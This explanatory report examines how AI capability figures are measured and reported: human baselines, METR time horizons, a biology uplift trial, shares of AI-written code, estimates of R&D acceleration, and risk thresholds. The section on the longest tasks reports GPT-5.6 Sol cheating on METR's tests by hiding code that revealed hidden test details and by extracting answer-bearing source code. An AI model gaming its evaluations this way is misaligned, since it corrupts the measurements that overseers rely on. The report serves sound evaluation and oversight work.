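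The second fault can remain even when the model and the experts get identical questions. If the model has a search tool and the experts don't, or if the experts are badly paid and give up after ten minutes, the comparison measures more than knowledge. A fair comparison doesn't always require identical conditions, since people and models need different conditions to perform at their best, but readers need to know what the differences were.

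The checklist by Wei and colleagues covers how to design, run and report a baseline, so researchers can use it before they recruit anyone. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests by McCaslin and colleagues, has similar requirements for model reports. Under STREAM, developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the testers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. If there is no human baseline, the developer should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and offer another reference point. This can be an earlier model's score, so Google's comparison would have been acceptable if Google had explained why it left out the experts.

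Even one group of people taking one test can produce two very different human scores. ARC Prize reported that people averaged 60% on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the game-based benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra got two scores. It also reported that each task was solved by at least two people, and by that measure the human score is 100%. A model that scores 80% is therefore above or below the human score, depending on which figure its developer quotes.

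These figures are consistent. If ten people each solve six out of ten tasks, but not the same six, the average is 60% and the group may still solve all ten. The 100% shows that people can solve the tasks, which is useful to know when a model fails them, but it doesn't describe what any one person can do. It also tends to rise as more people try, while the average doesn't. If each person has a 20% chance of solving a task, the probability that at least two succeed is about 62% with ten people and 99% with thirty.

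### Scores in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their abilities in terms of human performance. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

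METR measures how long each task takes a person by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

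Unlike most professionals, the people METR hires to do its tasks don't already know the project they're working on. METR therefore thinks that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take in an ordinary job, and that a two-hour horizon is closer to two hours of work by a new hire. Some tasks have no reliable human time. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest.

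METR also leaves out people's failed attempts, because they often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a forum post that reanalyzes METR's data, found that counting these failures raised models' horizons by 28–47%. A failed five-hour attempt suggests that a task takes longer than five hours, so including it makes the task look harder and the models that solve it look better. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The reanalysis hasn't been peer reviewed, and AI wrote nearly all of its code, but its main conclusion agrees with METR's view that the trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon.

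### Why 4 hours 49 minutes can also be 27 minutes

Each model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which predicts the probability of success from the human time. With h for the 50% horizon, t for the human time on a task, and b for how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, the probability is

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

When t equals h, P is 50%. METR can read off the horizon for any other success rate from the same curve.

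On METR's original task set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The two figures differ only in the required reliability. At 80%, successes outnumber failures by four to one, and the curve reaches that ratio only for tasks about 11 times shorter. This implies a b of about 0.58, so doubling the length of a task reduces the odds of success by only a third. If each doubling had halved the odds, the same 50% horizon would have come with an 80% horizon of 72 minutes.

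This makes the 80% figure hard to interpret. A gentle slope can mean that a model is unreliable on short tasks or that it does surprisingly well on long ones. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), explains that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit both ends separately. If a model improves on very long tasks, the curve flattens and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the model is no worse at short tasks. A lower 80% horizon therefore doesn't by itself show that a newer model is less reliable.

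Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used a more flexible curve to reanalyse results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks hardly became more difficult for AI as human time increased from about 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 27-minute figure also needs caution because it lies at the edge of that range, where success barely depends on task length and a small error in the success rate can move the 80% point a long way.

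The 50% figure is uncertain too. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the METR author writes that he doesn't know whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The figure also comes from one set of tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks, corrected or removed some old ones, and retested several models.

| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, expanded tasks | Change |
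|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The older model's estimated horizon fell and the newer models' rose, which made progress look faster. The estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. About five weeks later, METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). Someone who compares one model's old estimate with another's revised estimate could mistake these revisions for progress.

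### When a model cheats on the longest tasks

GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a single scoring decision can matter more than everything else. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed details of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

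METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make a model look weaker than it is, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. That is why the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

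METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. A launch post that quoted only "11.3 hours" would have followed METR's standard method but misled readers about how much METR knew. METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often the model cheats.

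Part of the difficulty is that models have become too capable for the existing tasks. METR has warned since May 2026 that its task set can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR released on 20 November, presents newer results on public models. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

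These results support a common criticism of the time horizon, that it is more informative about tasks a computer can grade than about work in general. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. METR partly agrees. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, and has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. It has also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that rely on vision than for software tasks. Naam and METR disagree mainly about how far anyone can extrapolate from the chart, and METR's caveats rule out reading it as a forecast for all jobs.

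*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, makes the opposite criticism. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so requiring 50% success at every length may hold models to a higher standard than the people they are supposed to match. The post instead compares models' success rates with people's, and suggests that models could match people around 2026 or 2027, with considerable uncertainty. This approach seems sound in principle, but the data are weak. METR has given little weight to its human success rates because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. A model that succeeds more often than people who gave up early hasn't necessarily matched what those people could do.

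### What can people do without AI?

For misuse, it matters how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Researchers call this difference uplift. To measure it, they need a control group with the same task and the same ordinary tools but no AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet only and 77 to use the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. Participants then worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the experiment used a harmless stand-in that carries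 genes. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from assessed the results.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) managed this, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

The cell-growing task shows most clearly why a control group matters. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The estimated uplift is the difference of 13.5 percentage points, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Without the control group's result, the 68.8% would look alarming, because experts had expected novices to struggle without a teacher. Reporting only that figure would also credit the AI with a large amount of success that people could achieve with search engines and videos. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single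 AI model.

Asking users how much AI helped them wouldn't have been a good substitute. During the study, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

The experiment also shows why comparing models with experts can't replace measuring uplift. Participants could use several models, including Gemini 2.5 models from the generation that matched or beat experts on written tests. The models ran without the safety classifiers that might have blocked dangerous questions. Yet novices with these models didn't complete the central tasks significantly more often than novices without them. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong, whereas experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language. Some of the work also depends on manual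 skill. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences or recommended the wrong materials.

This result does not rule out uplift from the models, because so few people in either group completed the central tasks that the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% in the internet group and 40% in the AI group. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

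Measures of partial progress favoured the AI group. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group completed the step, and the group's members grew cells successfully about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range the model considers 95% probable) from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they registered in advance. Still, a modest benefit fits the results better than no benefit.

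The experiment also had limits that a larger group wouldn't have fixed. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, so the experiment didn't test whether AI could help someone obtain them. Participants could use AI only during their sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though the models could have examined photographs of their work. More determined or better-trained users might have gained more from the AI.

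The models used in the trial are now outdated. Participants did most of their work before GPT-5 became available on 7 August, with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the final week. Hong and colleagues note that later biology tools make fewer errors in sequence analysis, one of the main obstacles in the DNA task. They advise against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk, even for the models available at the time. The trial did not compare any 2026 model with its control group, so a developer that cites it as evidence about such a model would be relying on results from older ones.

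## What do figures on AI doing the developer's own work measure?

AI developers also publish figures on the work their models do inside the company, such as writing code and running experiments. The best-known figures measure how much of the work AI takes part in, not how much faster the work gets done. Readers still use these figures to judge how much AI is speeding up its own development. If models do much of the research, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner than past trends suggest.

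### Three figures and their denominators

Google reported that AI wrote 25% of its new code, later 50%, and then 75%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (added to its shared codebase) as of May 2026. In September, Anthropic added an index by which Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from less than 1% in February.

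| Figure | What it counts | Denominator | Who rated it | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 25%, 50% and 75% | Code that AI wrote | All new code at Google | Google | No, the codebase is private |
| Anthropic, over 80% | Lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude | All lines merged to production | Anthropic's own tracking software | No, the codebase is private |
| Anthropic, 26% | Work that Claude mostly completes while a person supervises | The AI research and development work that Anthropic measured | Claude | Not yet, though Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators |

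It is unclear from Google's percentages whether "code" means characters, lines or whole changes, and whether a line still counts as AI-written after an engineer has rewritten half of it. Anthropic is more specific about its 80% figure, which covers only production code. Its executives had publicly estimated that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, but that included scripts and experiments that never reach a product. The total used for the 80% figure also includes some lines that neither Claude nor a person wrote, such as code that conventional software generates automatically. If Claude wrote 800 of 1,000 merged lines, other software generated 100 and people typed 100, Claude's share would be 80% of all lines but 89% of those that a person or Claude wrote.

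These differences make it hard to follow the share over time. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed the 90% figure when it circulated in 2025. In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company-wide figure was between 70% and 90%, while the head of its Claude Code product said that AI wrote all of his own code. The figures of 90%, "70% to 90%" and "over 80%" have different denominators, so a reader who compared them by date could conclude, without good evidence, that AI's share had stalled.

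Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Fortune also cites Microsoft's figure of about 30%, from April 2025, and a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of US Python functions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Outside researchers can repeat the study because it uses public code, but they can't repeat the companies' measurements. However, the study counted functions rather than lines of code.

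### How AI can write 80% of the code and raise output by 25%

If AI writes 80% of the code, it does not follow that people now produce five times as much, even though they write only a fifth of the code themselves. For example, a hypothetical software team needed 1,000 lines of code and 100 hours of work for each new feature before it used AI. Writing the code took 40 of those hours, and deciding what to build, testing it and discussing it with colleagues took the other 60.

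AI now writes 80% of the team's lines. Its code is wordier, so a feature takes 1,500 lines, of which people write 300. Writing those 300 lines takes them 12 hours at their old speed, and they spend another 8 hours checking the AI's code.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours writing code, per feature | 40 | 12 |
| Hours checking the AI's code, per feature | 0 | 8 |
| Hours on everything else, per feature | 60 | 60 |
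| Total hours per feature | 100 | 80 |
| Features finished in 400 hours | 4 | 5 |
| Lines written in 400 hours | 4,000 | 7,500 |

The team produces 88% more lines but only 25% more features. Better AI coding alone can't help it much further, because the other 60 hours remain. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If coding takes up a share c of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

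1/(1 − c + c/s)

times faster. With c at 0.4, even instant code that needs no checking would make the team only 1.67 times as fast. Anthropic invokes the same law, and says that human code review has become a bottleneck as its engineers produce more code.

The share can also understate what AI contributes. An assistant that finds the cause of a crash may save days of work without adding a line of code. And once the share nears 100%, it can hardly rise further, even if the work keeps getting faster.

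### What happened to output?

Two studies published in 2026 measured what developers produce rather than who writes the lines. A July study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers and reported pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, so it is closer to finished work than a line of code is, but developers can also raise the number by splitting their work into smaller pieces. In September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while releases, the versions that developers make available to users, rose by 30%. The 180% is the top of a range, so the usual gap between the two gains may be smaller than these numbers suggest. Still, as in the invented team, the gain is much smaller when the measure is closer to what users receive.

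Anthropic's own output figure is much larger. The company says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (The introduction instead gives 2021–2025 as the baseline for the eightfold figure. Output per engineer had begun to climb in 2025, so that baseline should be higher, and the two comparisons can't both be exact.) Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it counts lines without regard to their quality.

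The eightfold increase is also a problem for simple versions of Amdahl's law, which Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used to model how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers. As a commenter on his post points out, if half of the original work was something other than coding, and that half was a strict bottleneck, code output could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore means that the other work has also become faster, or that people are writing code they once wouldn't have thought worth the effort. Anthropic provides evidence of the second, describing staff who build exploratory tools and make long-postponed repairs. These repairs include more than 800 fixes by Claude in April, which made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent four years on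 them without AI, so Anthropic didn't gain four years of progress.

Surveys also give high figures. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic research staff gave a median estimate that the company's Mythos Preview model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff with access to the company's strongest internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. That figure came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat service. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because staff answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had also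 criticized a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

An internal study that Anthropic released in October found that by August, the AI agents employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. But agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, and the share of sessions devoted to setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% to 22% between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Anthropic estimated that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could have taken more than half the working week, according to iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026).

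### What does it mean that Claude "leads" 26% of the work?

Anthropic's index covers more than code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5.

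Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude leads 26% of the work and "also collaborates" on about 90%. The 90% includes the 26%, since separate shares would total more than 100%. So Claude collaborates on roughly two thirds of the work without leading it.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed; a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. So Anthropic's product rated its own contribution, using records that outsiders can't see.

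That doesn't mean the ratings are inflated. Anthropic has published one check on Claude as a judge, from a different exercise. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models what they would do next. A Claude judge that knew how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it doesn't always side with Claude. A reader who saw only the 64% figure might conclude that Claude generally has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. A more direct test of the index would be to have people rate a sample of the same tasks and see how often they agree with Claude.

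The rise from under 1% to 26% is also hard to interpret, because the index measures how much work has passed a threshold. Suppose most tasks were just below "leads" in February and a slightly better model pushed a quarter of them over it. The index would jump even though people's working days had barely changed. Later improvements within AL4 wouldn't change the index. The result also depends on how tasks are weighted, since a common ten-minute task and a rare month-long one can count equally or very differently.

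Even if the ratings were perfect, the index wouldn't measure how much AI speeds up the work. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time and all of that work becomes instantaneous, while everything else stays the same. The work as a whole would then go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If the 64% at the collaborating level also took half as long, the speed-up would be about 2.4 times. Both results are compatible with the same index, and both ignore the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run.

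### Has progress doubled?

Anthropic has separately estimated how much faster its models are improving, because its safety policy sets out consequences if AI doubles the pace of progress. In August, when Claude led 26% of the work, the company said in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This meant it had found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI.

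The private version of that risk report was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR read this version and calculated from one of its indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, yet a reader told only whether the estimate was above or below two would think those results conflicted.

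METR also made its own estimate after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies heavily on a capability index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the reason, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

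*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also says that progress in the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, could have been unusually slow, so a return to normal would look like acceleration. The index uses easily checked tasks, so it may overstate progress on messier work.

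Anthropic's published estimates have risen quickly, from at least 1.5 in September's model report for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's estimate of 1.9 followed in November. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up between these dates.

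On 10 November, Anthropic updated its August statement, announcing in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its doubling threshold. It based this decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic wrote in its model report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, that it doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold. Because the new decision rests on a forecast, it doesn't mean that Anthropic has observed the doubling it hadn't found in August.

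### Are imperfect internal figures worth publishing?

Anthropic argues that only data from inside AI companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development. It plans to publish its index regularly. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, supports the general point. It says the available evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies, and calls for better access to indicators from inside the companies, even though they are hard to interpret.

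An imperfect measure can still show change if its definition stays fixed. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic warns readers not to treat the 52-fold figure as a real-world speed-up, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Comparing the models with each other is more useful, as is comparing them with a skilled researcher, who would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

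Ramez Naam, who has also criticised forecasts based on METR's chart of time horizons, is more sceptical. In September he asked where the "intelligence explosion" was, and interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. He argues that models can improve rapidly on tasks with clear answers, and write most of a company's code, without getting much better at the research that matters. METR's later estimate doesn't refute this, since it also depends mostly on well-defined tasks, but it weakens any argument based only on public models. thezvi notes that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that there was a single jump and no lasting acceleration, but that the unreleased models make this argument much harder to maintain.

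Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concedes that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help competitors speed up as well. His reason is plausible for the methods behind the acceleration but weaker for how the company weights and rates the tasks in its index. Publishing the weights and ratings would help readers interpret the 26% without telling a competitor how to train a better model.

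## What does a risk threshold tell the reader?

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is unusual because it includes a number, the factor of two. Most risk thresholds describe only in words what a model could do or help someone do, and the developer judges, mostly from indirect evidence, whether a model has reached that level.

### From a threat to a decision

A developer begins with a threat scenario, then defines the level of capability that would make it much more likely. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, someone with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, makes and uses a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the level at a model that can "significantly help" such people, and the company's model reports call this level CB-1. A higher level, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19.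 A model reaches CB-2 if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates could use it for work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

Developers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use proxies, which test skills that building one would require. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives results for three kinds of test relevant to CB-1, each with a mark at which Anthropic considers the result notable.

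| Test | Notable result | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to obtain a virus (two tasks) | above 0.80 | 0.802 and 0.872 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.59 |
| Designing DNA that evades the screening by companies that make DNA to order | success for all 10 pathogens with at least one method | 7 of 10 |

There is no formula for turning these results into a decision. Anthropic wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. It treated Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 because the model is broadly more capable than earlier models that Anthropic had "conservatively treated" the same way.

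The decision then determines the safeguards. For CB-1, they include filters that block dangerous requests in real time, exemptions for vetted users, and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic believes these measures make the risk of catastrophe low but not negligible. A model can reach a dangerous level of capability and still have a low risk rating, because the rating describes the risk that remains after the safeguards.

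### The logic of a rule-out test

Many of the proxies are rule-out tests, which measure something a model would need in order to be dangerous. If guiding a novice through making a virus requires working out why an experiment failed, a model that can't do this can't give the novice much help. Passing the test shows that a model has one of the necessary skills, but it may lack the others.

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time. A harmless one would pass 60% of the time, since the test covers only one of the skills. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is dangerous after it fails the test is

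(0.2 × 0.05)/(0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 3%,

and after it passes, the probability is

(0.2 × 0.95)/(0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 28%.

It is very reassuring when a model fails the test, but a pass should leave the developer only a little more worried. This is also true when the pass mark is the experts' average score. For example, models that matched experts on written tests didn't significantly help novices complete the central tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial.

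A failure is only this informative if the testers got the model to perform at its best. If refusals or poor software halved both pass rates, a failure would lower the developer's probability of danger only from 20% to about 16%.

Rule-out tests also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic used to rely on a set of programming and research tasks to rule out that a model could greatly speed up AI research. Opus 5 beat the top human marks on all but two of them, and Anthropic concluded that the set "no longer provides evidence" that the model falls short of the threshold.

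Failing at one skill would be enough to rule out the danger if that skill were necessary for it. But the two tasks that Opus 5 failed don't seem to test such a skill. On one of them, time series forecasting, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.7 passed the mark that Opus 5 missed, so missing it is very weak evidence that a model is bad at research.

Anthropic instead based its decision mainly on its staff's experience of using Opus 5, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers. It also considered a capability index and internal measures of how much AI speeds up its work, but it publishes only some of those measures. This evidence may be more relevant than the old tasks, but outsiders can't reproduce it. In February, Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

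### "Cannot rule out" and "meets"

Once a model passes the rule-out tests, the developer has to decide how to treat it without proof either way. In February 2026, OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. OpenAI wrote in the model report that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High, but could not rule it out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high'", according to Fortune (2026). Someone who read only his post would have thought OpenAI had found that the model reached High, when it had applied the level as a precaution.

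OpenAI's statements about whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold became more certain over four weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. By 18 August, the company had "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated on 1 September that the company now believed Astra met the threshold. The launch-day post, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dropped "believe" and called Astra the company's first model to reach Critical.

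OpenAI had more direct evidence than proxies of what Astra could do. A model counts as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the benchmark's answers might have been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

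These results show that Astra has at least part of the dangerous capability itself, which passing a rule-out test can't show. But OpenAI still had to judge that success against a browser and an operating system was enough to represent "many" critical systems.

The difference between the two standards of evidence matters to anyone who uses the labels to track progress. GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI labeled High, came about seven months before the first it labeled Critical. If GPT-5.3-Codex actually fell short of High, a later model was the first to reach it, and the real interval was shorter. The difference matters less to someone who only wants to know which safeguards are in place, since OpenAI applied its High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex anyway.

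### How close was the model?

If a developer reports only that a model has not reached a risk threshold, the reader can't tell whether the model was far below it or just short of it. Google DeepMind deals with this by setting an alert threshold below each of its risk thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. In its June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company said the model had reached none of these levels but had passed the alert threshold for one of them, which covers help with cyberattacks. Google thought a revised model might reach that level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards.

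OpenAI has sometimes given similar warnings in words. In its model report for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI wrote that the model was not High in cybersecurity but that it expected models to cross the threshold in the near future. Its next two coding models were GPT-5.2-Codex, which it judged "very capable" but again not High, and GPT-5.3-Codex. If a table had listed only "not High" for the first two models, readers would have had no warning of what was coming. The developer defines an alert threshold beforehand, so readers don't depend on the developer choosing to add a warning.

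### Why Anthropic judged CB-2 not reached

Anthropic handles doubt about its two biological thresholds in opposite ways. When it isn't sure whether a model has reached CB-1, it treats the model as having reached it. But it judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Opus 5 had already passed the main cutoff scores on Anthropic's automated CB-2 tests. In one test, models had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform and design better ones. Opus 5's average was above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people who took the same test. Anthropic calls this skill "necessary but insufficient" for designing new biological sequences, so the test could no longer rule out that Opus 5 was able to design them.

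Anthropic instead pointed to weaknesses that appeared in longer projects. It gave models 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs after it stopped trying to tell the two proteins apart. The other delivered none and produced no output for the last eight hours. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5, which it had already judged below CB-2.

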